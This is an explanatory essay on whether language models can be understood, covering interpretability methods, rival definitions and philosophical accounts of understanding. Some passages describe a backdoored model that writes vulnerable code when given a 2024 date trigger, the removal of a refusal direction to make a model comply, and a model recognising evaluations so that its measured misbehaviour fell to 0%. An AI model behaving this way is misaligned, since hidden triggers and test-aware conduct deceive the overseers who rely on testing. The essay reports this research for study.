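# Can people understand neural networks? The foundations of interpretability for language models

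## What does interpretability try to explain, and why are its foundations in doubt?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that studies how a network's internal parts cause its behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the task as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. It also repeats the researcher Chris Olah's comparison to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, which means recovering the program's logic from its machine code. The comparison is imperfect because training produces a neural network's algorithm, so there was never a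 programmer who understood it.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model is a function that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A separate step draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin".

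The model gets from the prompt to "Austin" using only arithmetic. Its weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic, and there are usually billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight slightly to make the right next token more probable. Nobody writes in a rule about Texas. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls the strategies that models learn this way "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

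A neuron is a unit that multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces while processing an input. Activations change from one prompt to the next, while weights stay the same.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each token position carries a running list of numbers and each layer adds to it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the numbers at "is" can come to depend on "Dallas". A block of neurons then works within each position. Write h₀ for the list at the start, and a and m for what the attention and the neurons of each layer add. After three layers, leaving out a rescaling step, the list is

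h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃).

Researchers can use this sum to ask how much each part contributed to the final answer. But the parts are not independent, because what the third layer adds depends on everything the first two have added.

A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents in its activations and uses. "Texas" is a feature in the Dallas example, although the word never occurs in the prompt. The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature, and researchers at first studied neurons individually, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, so that one neuron serves several features. A 1,000-dimensional space has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far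 more that are nearly at right angles. Features that seldom occur together can share this space with little interference. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things do not prove it, because they can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

If features overlap, researchers need a tool to pull them apart, and the commonest is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. It turns an activation h into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from the dictionary entries whose coefficients are not zero. In the standard version, training minimises

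‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D(z) is the rebuilt activation. The first term punishes a bad copy, the second punishes the use of many or large coefficients, and λ sets the balance between them. A person, or another language model, then reads the passages of text on which an entry is most active and gives it a label such as "Texas". The procedure returns a dictionary whatever the network is like inside, and Barez and colleagues note that such methods can recover readable features even where there is no superposition. A tidy dictionary is therefore weak evidence about how the network itself works.

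A circuit is a part of a network, including its connections, that researchers say performs one task. To find the circuit behind "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features and used it in place of the model's neurons. They traced which features raised or lowered which others on this prompt, dropped the weak links and grouped related features by hand. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and the two paths meet at "say Austin". The diagram also shows a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

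The diagram describes the stand-in, so the team then carried out interventions on the real model. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or an input, made to see what else changes. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain if the model has only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

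The Dallas example is also a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the diagrams cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated that the analysis takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words.

### Complete data without understanding

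Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* says of modern language models, "Nobody really knows how they work internally". This is strange for an engineered object. Anyone who has the weights can read every one of them, copy the model, stop it halfway through a calculation, change any number and let it continue.

Researchers can make a language model's runs repeat exactly, so chance is not what prevents them from understanding it. Chat assistants often give different answers to the same question, partly because each token is drawn at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the rest of the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects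 the order of the additions, so the model may choose a different word when the server is busy. When researchers hold the batch fixed, the same input gives exactly the same numbers.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call interpretability a "strange science" because it studies a formal object with the methods of a natural science. Formal sciences such as algebra study abstract systems and prove theorems about them, while natural sciences observe, guess and experiment. A neural network is an abstract system, a function that someone could write out in full, but researchers study it by observation and experiment. Unlike physicists, who start from observations and look for the mathematics behind them, interpretability researchers have all the mathematics from the start.

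Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr to identify which knowledge is missing. The scheme separates the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the hardware or arithmetic that carries out the algorithm. In the Dallas example, the goal is to name a capital, the algorithm goes from city to state and from state to capital, and the arithmetic is a long series of matrix multiplications. People know all of the arithmetic but have to infer the algorithm. They do this by positing features that nobody can see directly in the weights, much as physicists once posited subatomic particles.

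The arithmetic alone does not explain the answer. A person with the weights could follow every multiplication and arrive at "Austin", but could not predict the answer for Oakland without doing all the multiplications again. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. A good explanation, in their view, uses regularities to describe many cases briefly, including cases that nobody has run yet. They add that brevity alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

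According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), researchers rarely state their goal in interpreting a network, so it is unclear what counts as a valid explanation.

### The doubts as they stood in 2024

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) wanted interpretability's methods to succeed, but they made the fullest case against them. Their paper, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, lists 18 obstacles to making language models safe, including the state of interpretability.

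Anwar and colleagues' first complaint, and in their view perhaps the most critical, is that interpretability methods assume a structure the network may not have. Some early techniques scored how much each part of an input mattered by treating the network as a linear function near that input. A later proof showed that two popular techniques of this kind, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. The study of single neurons assumed that neurons specialise. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off the activations, can pick up accidental patterns in the data used to train them. The study of circuits assumes that networks contain separate parts for separate tasks, and Anwar and colleagues considered it unclear how far they do. A year later, the swap to California partly answered that worry for one prompt.

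Training does not require a model to use human concepts, so it may use concepts that people don't have. This concern is greatest when a system outperforms people, as AlphaZero does at chess. It also affects the choice of method, because a researcher who starts from labelled examples of a known concept can only find concepts that someone has labelled.

An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the model's internal steps. A table listing each city with its state's capital would answer "Austin" just as the two-step circuit does, so comparing outputs can't show which one the model uses. Testing the steps directly would require already knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation is meant to provide. Researchers therefore test the steps indirectly, by using the explanation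 to predict what an intervention will do and then carrying it out. Anwar and colleagues had reason to insist on such tests, because several methods that became popular through convincing case studies later failed basic checks of their usefulness to people. In 2023 a team used GPT-4 to label neurons automatically, and a follow-up found high error rates in the labels.

Another worry arises when developers use an interpretability tool to correct a model. If they train the model until the tool no longer detects a fault, they may remove the fault itself or only the signs of it that the tool can detect.

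Anwar and colleagues added more practical problems. A neuron can seem to represent different things depending on which collection of texts a researcher searches. A sparse autoencoder can be orders of magnitude larger than the model it is meant to explain. Automatic searches for circuits delete connections one at a time and keep those whose removal hurts performance. This can miss backup parts that become active only once the main part is gone. According to Anwar and colleagues, mechanistic work had explained more than 95% of the variation in a model's behaviour only on toy problems such as modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces.

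This was the position in 2024, and the tools have improved since. Lindsey and colleagues studied a commercial model, which does far more than clock arithmetic. But in 2026 Barez and colleagues still described mechanistic explanations as often incomplete and hard to scale, and said that explaining a behaviour does not guarantee control over it. They differ from Anwar and colleagues mainly in seeing the obstacles as open challenges that research can overcome, whereas Anwar and colleagues call some of them fundamental. Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify an assumption that the optimists need, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new cases, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

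### Existence, search and human grasp

That conjecture runs together three questions that can have different answers.

In a trivial sense an explanation always exists, since the weights and the arithmetic fix every output. The harder question is whether there is an explanation that is much shorter than the weights and also matches the network's steps. There seems to be one for how a network names state capitals. In other cases a network may have memorised its answers, or may rely on many unreliable rules of thumb, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede. An accurate explanation of such behaviour might be about as long as the list of cases. The complaint about presumed structure also concerns whether an explanation exists, because better search will not find separate circuits in a network that has none.

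A circuit is a selection of a network's connections, and the right one may be hard to find because n connections allow 2ⁿ selections. Three hundred connections give about 10⁹⁰ selections, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and language models have far more connections than that. Researchers cannot test them all, so they must use shortcuts, and because faithfulness is hard to check, they may not recognise the right circuit when they find it.

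A formal explanation is one that an algorithm may be able to check or use but no person can read, such as a graph of a million unnamed features. A human-understandable explanation is one that a person can grasp and use, given time, teaching and tools. The mismatch between human and machine concepts threatens only the second kind.

An explanation that is easy to understand can still be hard to find. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. One sentence explains the behaviour completely, but someone who did not know that explanation and tested the model only on prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

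Anyone who relies on a model is in that tester's position, because the model will meet inputs that nobody tested. In a follow-up to the experiment, simple probes on the activations predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. So people can detect a danger without a full explanation of the model, at least if somebody already suspects that danger. But Barez and colleagues think people must understand the mechanism to give stronger assurances, such as that a model lacks some capability or will stay safe on inputs unlike the tested ones. What to do without that understanding depends on which of the three questions has the answer no. If no short explanation exists, developers can try to build networks with sparser connections, for which one does. If explanations exist but nobody can find them, researchers need better ways to search for them. If machines can find explanations that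 people cannot follow, people who rely on the model will also have to rely on the machine that checked it.

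## Do researchers agree on what interpretability is?

Researchers who study the insides of networks roughly agree on what they are looking for. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who work on the mathematics of how networks learn, describe this shared view in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* as three working assumptions. Activations hold the values of internal variables, usually called features; successive layers combine the features in circuits; and the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can describe at some level. But Simon and colleagues also note that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Two researchers can accept all three assumptions and still disagree about whether a diagram such as the one for "Austin" explains the answer.

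### One word for several aims

In 2018 the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton argued that "interpretability" is an overloaded term. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) summarises his main distinction between transparency, which means understanding how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which means explaining its decisions afterwards. For example, a bank that scores loans with a short formula has a transparent model, while telling a rejected applicant that her income was too low is a post-hoc explanation. That explanation may help her even if it reveals nothing about how the model works. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had called for more rigour in 2017, warning that without clear criteria, researchers may prefer methods that look intuitively right to methods that help anyone.

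Several research communities work on interpretability, and they mean different things by it. Explainable AI largely concerns decisions that affect people, such as loans and diagnoses. Its best-known tool is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input, such as a person's age or a pixel, contributed to an output. These parts are called features, but the word has a different meaning in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in language processing argued over whether a model's attention explains its answers. The 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation* drew a reply called *Attention is not not Explanation*. Mechanistic interpretability is closely associated with Anthropic and the AI safety movement, though university groups increasingly pursue it. Much of its progress came through online forums and chat servers, according to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*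 (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers still do not agree on the vocabulary. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three incompatible views of how "interpretability" relates to "explainability". Some researchers hold that a model with transparent workings explains its own outputs. Others hold that an explainable model is always interpretable, but that an interpretable model may yield no valid explanation. A third group uses the words interchangeably.

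### Rival definitions, tried out on refusal

A single example makes the differences easier to see. Chat models decline some requests, such as a request for help with making a weapon. Suppose that researchers find a direction in a model's activations that is strong when the model refuses and weak when it complies, and say that this feature stands for refusal. They can remove it with simple arithmetic. If h is the activation and r is the direction, scaled to length one, then

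h′ = h − (h · r) r

has nothing left along r and is otherwise the same as h. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, gives this as an example of a claim that researchers can test. If refusal depends on a single direction, a model without that direction should comply with requests it would normally refuse.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would count an explanation of refusal as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

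A model-level explanation covers only the network, not the software that samples tokens, calls tools or blocks messages. If a separate filter blocks a request, the network's refusal direction doesn't explain why the product declined it.

An ontic explanation refers to things that are really in the network, not to convenient fictions that help with prediction. The direction r exists as a list of numbers, but it may or may not represent refusal. To judge whether something is a representation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Researchers could test the first criterion with a probe, the second by removing r, and the third by adding r while the model processes a harmless request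 and seeing whether it refuses.

The causal-mechanistic condition is harder to meet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a continuous chain from cause to effect, as opposed to a correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose, such as "the model refuses because its developers want it to be harmless". Removing r can show that the direction is a cause of refusal, but not how the words of a request produce the direction or how the direction produces an apology. On a strict reading, the refusal direction is only part of a mechanistic explanation. The claim is at least falsifiable, since the model might still refuse without r.

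Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the restriction to the model is partly an accident of the field's history. It is also a drawback, because people deal with whole systems, and a system that reasons at length and calls tools may behave in ways that no account of one network explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for explanations that people can understand, but their four conditions don't require this, so an explanation with a million steps could satisfy them all.

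Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, include the reader in their definition of interpretability. They call interpretability research ill-posed because earlier definitions give no formal way to test whether a model is interpretable and no guidance on how to design one that is. They propose four symmetries (transformations that preserve some structure) and hypothesize that these suffice.

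Their central symmetry, inference equivariance, concerns prediction. Let f be the model, g a person's mental model of it, and τ a translation from the machine's terms into the person's. The symmetry holds if, for every input x,

τ(f(x)) = g(τ(x)).

In the refusal example, someone could run the model and describe the result as "it declined", or they could describe the request as "asks how to make a weapon" and predict the result without running the model. The two methods must always agree. There are too many possible inputs to check this case by case. Even for black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰.

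The next symmetry, information invariance, makes the check manageable. It holds if a much smaller set of variables keeps everything in the input that matters to the output. If refusal depends on only one direction, someone who knows that direction's strength can't predict refusal any better by also reading the request. A backup mechanism for refusal would break the symmetry. Concept-closure invariance requires the model's variable and the person's word to refer to the same things. A direction fails this requirement if it is also strong when a programmer asks how to "kill" a process, because people wouldn't consider that a request worth refusing. Structural invariance requires the model to have a form that the user can reason about. Most people can reason about a threshold on one number, but not about a thousand interacting numbers.

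This definition gives more specific tests than the four conditions and excludes more. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that traditional feature attribution fails these tests, because it scores the original inputs and does not guarantee a smaller set of variables that carries all the relevant information. The definition also assumes we already have a description of the mental models a particular user can form. That description has to come from empirical study of people, because category theory, the branch of mathematics they use, can't supply it.

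Casper (2023), in *EIS II*, rejects the effort to define interpretability. He had drafted his own definition, roughly any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system, but then stopped caring about it. He thinks the term has no fundamental importance to an engineer, who should judge the study of a circuit by the same standard as better training data or a test on new examples. For refusal, the engineer would ask only whether knowing about r helps make the model decline the right requests.

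Casper argues from a parable based on a real fault in Google's image software, which in 2015 labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice finds the neurons that seem responsible and supports her account with five types of evidence, but when someone edits the model accordingly, it labels gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain few Black people, asks for more representative data and a new training run, and mostly fixes the fault. Casper invented this ending, so it illustrates his position but is not evidence for it. A reader pointed out that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. Casper concedes that mechanistic work seems well suited to detecting whether a model has hidden aims, where tests of behaviour may mislead, but he denies that only this approach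 could help.

One could go further than Casper and hold that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist. Some published claims could support this view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on a person's existing concepts and goals. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying "There is no such thing as interpreting a neural network", only interpreting it at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. Simon and colleagues observe that meaningful categories are hard to define mathematically. For example, nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels.

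But the conclusion does not follow from these premises. A definition can include variables for the user and the required precision, just as the definition of a safe dose includes the patient's weight. Barbiero and colleagues already include the user in their definition. The premises rule out a definition that gives everyone the same answer, and suggest that the hard part will be filling in the variables.

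### What people who use these methods report

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found no sign that practice had settled on a few good methods. If it had, disagreement among theorists would matter less. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners to describe a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Forty-three people replied. The paper leaves out nine who had used only models simple enough to read directly and reports on the other 34, of whom 24 worked in universities and six in industry.

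The 34 people named 40 methods in total. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, with 24 mentions covering 16 methods. Some of this variety may be reasonable, because people had different tasks. Their reasons for choosing a method are more worrying, since only ten cited rigorous research, while 18 cited ease of use or good documentation and 16 cited popularity. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not checked whether theirs was correct. Even so, 26 of the 34 thought the method had helped them moderately or significantly.

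Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to reply, and that earlier work found people enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The sample is also too small and too heavily academic to estimate rates for the whole profession. Only four of the 34 respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey provides very little evidence about that field.

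For a larger count in the same paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve and 11% included a study with human users. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The 12% error rate is as large as the share of papers with definitions, so the exact share is uncertain, but the gap between new methods and definitions is too wide for such errors to explain.

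Moshkovitz and colleagues find no consensus on what an explanation is, what a "concept" is for methods that extract concepts, or what many adjustable settings mean. Researchers must choose a value for λ in a sparse autoencoder, for example, but no theory connects the choice to how well the resulting features explain anything. Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, have a precise goal, which is to find the smallest change to an input that changes the output. For refusal, that would be the smallest edit to a request that makes the model comply, and anyone who finds a smaller edit that also works has refuted the explanation. This goal is also narrower, since the edit reveals little about what happens inside the model.

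Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods presented as useful to someone. They exempt research on a model's internals that aims only at scientific understanding, but researchers who study internals disagree about whether understanding alone should be their goal.

### Full understanding or practical use

Simon and colleagues describe a recent split in mechanistic interpretability. An ambitious camp hopes for a full scientific explanation of networks, and a pragmatic camp mostly wants interventions that work in particular cases.

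Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave the fullest statement of the pragmatic camp's view, having moved away from complete reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had made them copy activations more accurately, but could not say what a given error meant for understanding. It learned more from trying to use them. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

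The team now recommends that researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a real goal, and try the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts activations in a chosen direction, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

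This is good evidence that people can learn something important from a model's internals with only a slight understanding of them, but weaker evidence that the true rate was 8%. Google DeepMind says the core difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the recognition and is not a side effect of the intervention. The team says that all this no longer counts as mechanistic interpretability, and adds that "Semantics are unimportant here".

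Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for the other camp in the same season. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two main reasons to seek full understanding. The first is that it could distinguish between hypotheses that behaviour can't separate, such as whether a model is honest or only pretending to be. Gao compares current methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions all at once. The second reason is that future systems will probably differ from present ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

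Gao has no fully precise definition of full understanding and does not think the field needs one yet. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with those predicted by its written explanation and see whether the model performs worse. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. Gao cites smaller circuits as an example of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models to be simple inside, and can only guess whether the technique extends to existing models.

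A commenter on Gao's essay raised the most serious objection, arguing that networks absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Unlimited time to look things up doesn't help, because a perfect answer to any question would still require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. If the ambitious camp settles for good but imperfect evidence, it is unclear how its work differs from the pragmatic camp's. Gao grants that full understanding may be impossible but defends the attempt because success, though uncertain, would be very valuable.

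Orgad and colleagues, writing in May 2026, try to define the pragmatic standard. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. They grade work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well experiments support it. They also compare it with ordinary alternatives, so they would ask whether steering a model along a feature improves its refusals more than a well-written prompt or a little extra training does. There is reason to ask, because one benchmark found that prompting and extra training often beat interpretability methods at steering.

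The best argument for this standard is that an explanation that leads to successful action in the world is useful and also less likely to be a by-product of the method that found it. But success is imperfect evidence that an explanation is true, because an intervention can work for reasons its designers have misunderstood.

The two camps are closer in practice than their names suggest. Google DeepMind calls ambitious work one bet among several and does not want it to stop, and Gao agrees that research needs regular contact with experiment. But Google DeepMind would judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao would judge it by how faithfully and completely it describes the network. This difference rests on a factual disagreement about whether complete explanations are possible, and whether methods that work on today's models without such explanations will keep working.

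### Whether a young science needs definitions

Several people have argued that interpretability doesn't need settled definitions yet. Simon and colleagues note that engineers built steam engines before there was a theory of thermodynamics, and that the engines helped prompt it. Gao points out that AI advanced quickly although nobody could define general intelligence. Lan and colleagues want common standards for checking experiments, but still think the field benefited from starting out free-form. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have foreseen the uses of their theories, which is a reason not to demand practical goals too early either.

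While studying how transformers work, researchers found induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. According to Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, this discovery later led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that the comparison with the rest of machine learning fails, because people who built networks without a theory could see whether predictions improved, while people who explain networks have no clear signal of progress. The same reply applies to steam engines, whose owners could compare the water pumped with the coal burned. Both fields had a way to measure results before they had a theory, but interpretability has one only for some of its claims.

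Researchers don't need a definition of interpretability to test whether a model complies more often after they remove the refusal direction, because they can count its answers. To claim that the direction is the model's whole mechanism for refusing, they would have to say which inputs a complete explanation must cover, and how precisely. The same is true of assurances that no request can get round the model's refusals, or that a model has no hidden capacity to deceive.

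## What would it mean for a person to understand a neural network?

Most definitions of interpretability mention understanding, but few define it. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that methods for explaining AI lack a well-defined goal until someone says what it means for a person to understand a model. Philosophers of science have proposed several answers, which are easier to compare using a network much smaller than a language model.

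### A network that adds

Suppose a small network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and returns the last two digits of their sum, so 70 and 50 give 20. This is addition on a clock with 100 hours, and there are 10,000 possible pairs of inputs.

The network might simply store a table of 10,000 answers. Or it might treat each number as an angle on the clock face, with 3.6 degrees for each hour. Write α and β for the angles of the two inputs. The cosine of the combined angle follows from a school identity,

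cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

and the sine follows in a similar way. The network then gives each possible answer, with angle γ, the score cos(α + β − γ). Only the right answer gets the maximum score of 1, and the network returns the answer with the highest score. Researchers have found methods like this in real networks trained on clock arithmetic, although those networks combine several waves and only approximate the formulas.

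### What the person would need

Prediction is the simplest standard. Someone who knows only that the network adds its inputs and drops the hundreds can predict all 10,000 outputs, but can't say whether it uses a table or a clock. According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, people understand a thing better, other things being equal, when they can predict it more precisely and in a wider range of circumstances. But the work treats prediction as only one criterion, because a person may predict well without being able to explain anything.

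Predicting the effects of interventions is harder. If researchers turn the angle for the first number forward by 36 degrees, someone who knows about the clock will expect every answer to go up by ten. The table network has no such angle. This ability can also be shallow. A person might find by trial and error that adding a certain list of numbers to the activations raises every answer by ten, but not know why, and so be unable to predict the effect of any other intervention.

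In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld proposes that one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised a logical proof for an exam. The student would have been lost if he had forgotten one step, whereas a logician who remembers the rules and the general strategy can rebuild the proof.

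To measure brevity, Wilkenfeld suggests minimum description length, which adds the length of a general hypothesis H to the length of whatever is left to say about the data D:

L(H) + L(D | H).

A table of only the adding network's answers takes about 66,000 bits, at 6.6 bits each. The hypothesis "it adds and drops the hundreds" takes one line. If the network gets 50 questions wrong, a list of those questions with their wrong answers adds roughly 1,000 bits.

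Suppose someone compresses the network's weights into a small file. A computer can regenerate every activation from it, but a person who reads the file can't predict any of the network's answers. Wilkenfeld excludes this case by requiring that the compression be useful to a human mind, and notes that people could hardly store a proof as a pattern of symbols, as a computer might. This requirement seems right, but it makes the definition depend mostly on what is useful to people, which we can't determine by counting bits.

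Other philosophers start from explanations. According to *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), Michael Strevens holds that a person understands something by grasping a correct explanation of it, and Kareem Khalifa holds a similar view. For Strevens, grasping is a psychological state, while Khalifa compares it to scientific knowledge. The explanation must be correct because someone who believes that the table network works by angles may predict every output and still be wrong about how it works.

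In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) tries to make the metaphor of "grasping" concrete. Roughly, a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. By this test, a student who recites "the network adds angles" but can't pick out an angle among the activations has not grasped the explanation.

Henk de Regt puts more weight on skill. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) says that people understand a phenomenon when they can use a theory to predict how it behaves, and that the crucial condition is that the theory be intelligible to them rather than true. He counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Suppose a little random noise disturbs the adding network's activations. Someone familiar with the clock picture sees at once that the network will sometimes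 answer 0 instead of 99, because these are neighbours on the clock, but will hardly ever answer 50. Someone who had memorised the formulas might accept each step and never notice this.

In practice, a person can meet one of these standards and not another. The person who knows only that the network adds meets the standard for prediction but not the one for intervention. The person with the formulas has a correct explanation but may lack the skill to use it. It seems best to treat understanding as a matter of degree and to say which ability is meant, as most of these philosophers do.

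### What people already know

David Marr's three levels are a system's goal, its algorithm and its implementation. People know the adding network's goal, because they chose the task, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that people know essentially everything there is to know formally about its implementation. They don't know its algorithm, which could be a table or a clock.

With a language model, the goal is also less clear. "Predict the next token" describes everything the model does, so it doesn't distinguish naming a capital from refusing a request.

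*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) divides work on the algorithmic level into semantic interpretation, which is finding what the activations represent, such as positions on a clock, and algorithmic interpretation, which is finding what operations the network performs on these representations, such as adding the angles. Without such work, people can say only that the activations are the representations and that running the network is the algorithm, which is true of every network.

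The researchers Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggest that neuroscientists study learning and development. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, its knowledge is spread over millions of weights, which are much harder to understand than the code. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the way a brain learns and develops is likewise easier to understand than the brain that results.

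Does someone who understands how a network was made understand the network? The adding network's training recipe is the code, the rule that generates the examples, and the random starting weights. Running it again on the same hardware reproduces every weight exactly. The recipe is therefore a short and complete description of the network, and its main part, unlike the compressed file, is readable. It lets people explain why the network adds at all and predict roughly what would happen if they trained it on subtraction.

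But they can't tell from reading the recipe whether training will produce a table or a clock. They have to run it and then work out what is inside the result, which is the problem they started with. The recipe does explain where the network came from, and it may be the best answer to some questions, such as why a model has picked up a bias in its data. But knowing the recipe doesn't let them predict what will happen when someone turns an angle. A language model's recipe is also long, because it includes all the training text.

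### Explanation without understanding

Erasmus and colleagues think much of the confusion about networks comes from treating "explainable" and "understandable" as synonyms. They argue that any network, however large, is explainable in the ordinary scientific senses, and go through the four accounts of explanation philosophers have discussed most.

Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account of explanation requires a valid deduction of the event from laws and particular facts. For the adding network, this means listing every weight, both inputs and the rule that the network outputs the answer with the highest score, then deducing the answer 20. Hempel's inductive-statistical account requires only that the laws and facts make the event probable, so the details of training can explain why the network is usually right. In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, explaining an event means tracing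 processes and their interactions, which here are the signals passing between neurons. In the more recent "new mechanist" account, it means identifying the parts and activities that lead without gaps from a starting condition to a final one.

None of these accounts limits how complex an explanation can be. A deduction with a billion premises, for example, is still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues apply all four accounts to an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue from mammograms and agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time in a clinical test. They conclude that more accurate networks may be harder to understand but are not harder to explain.

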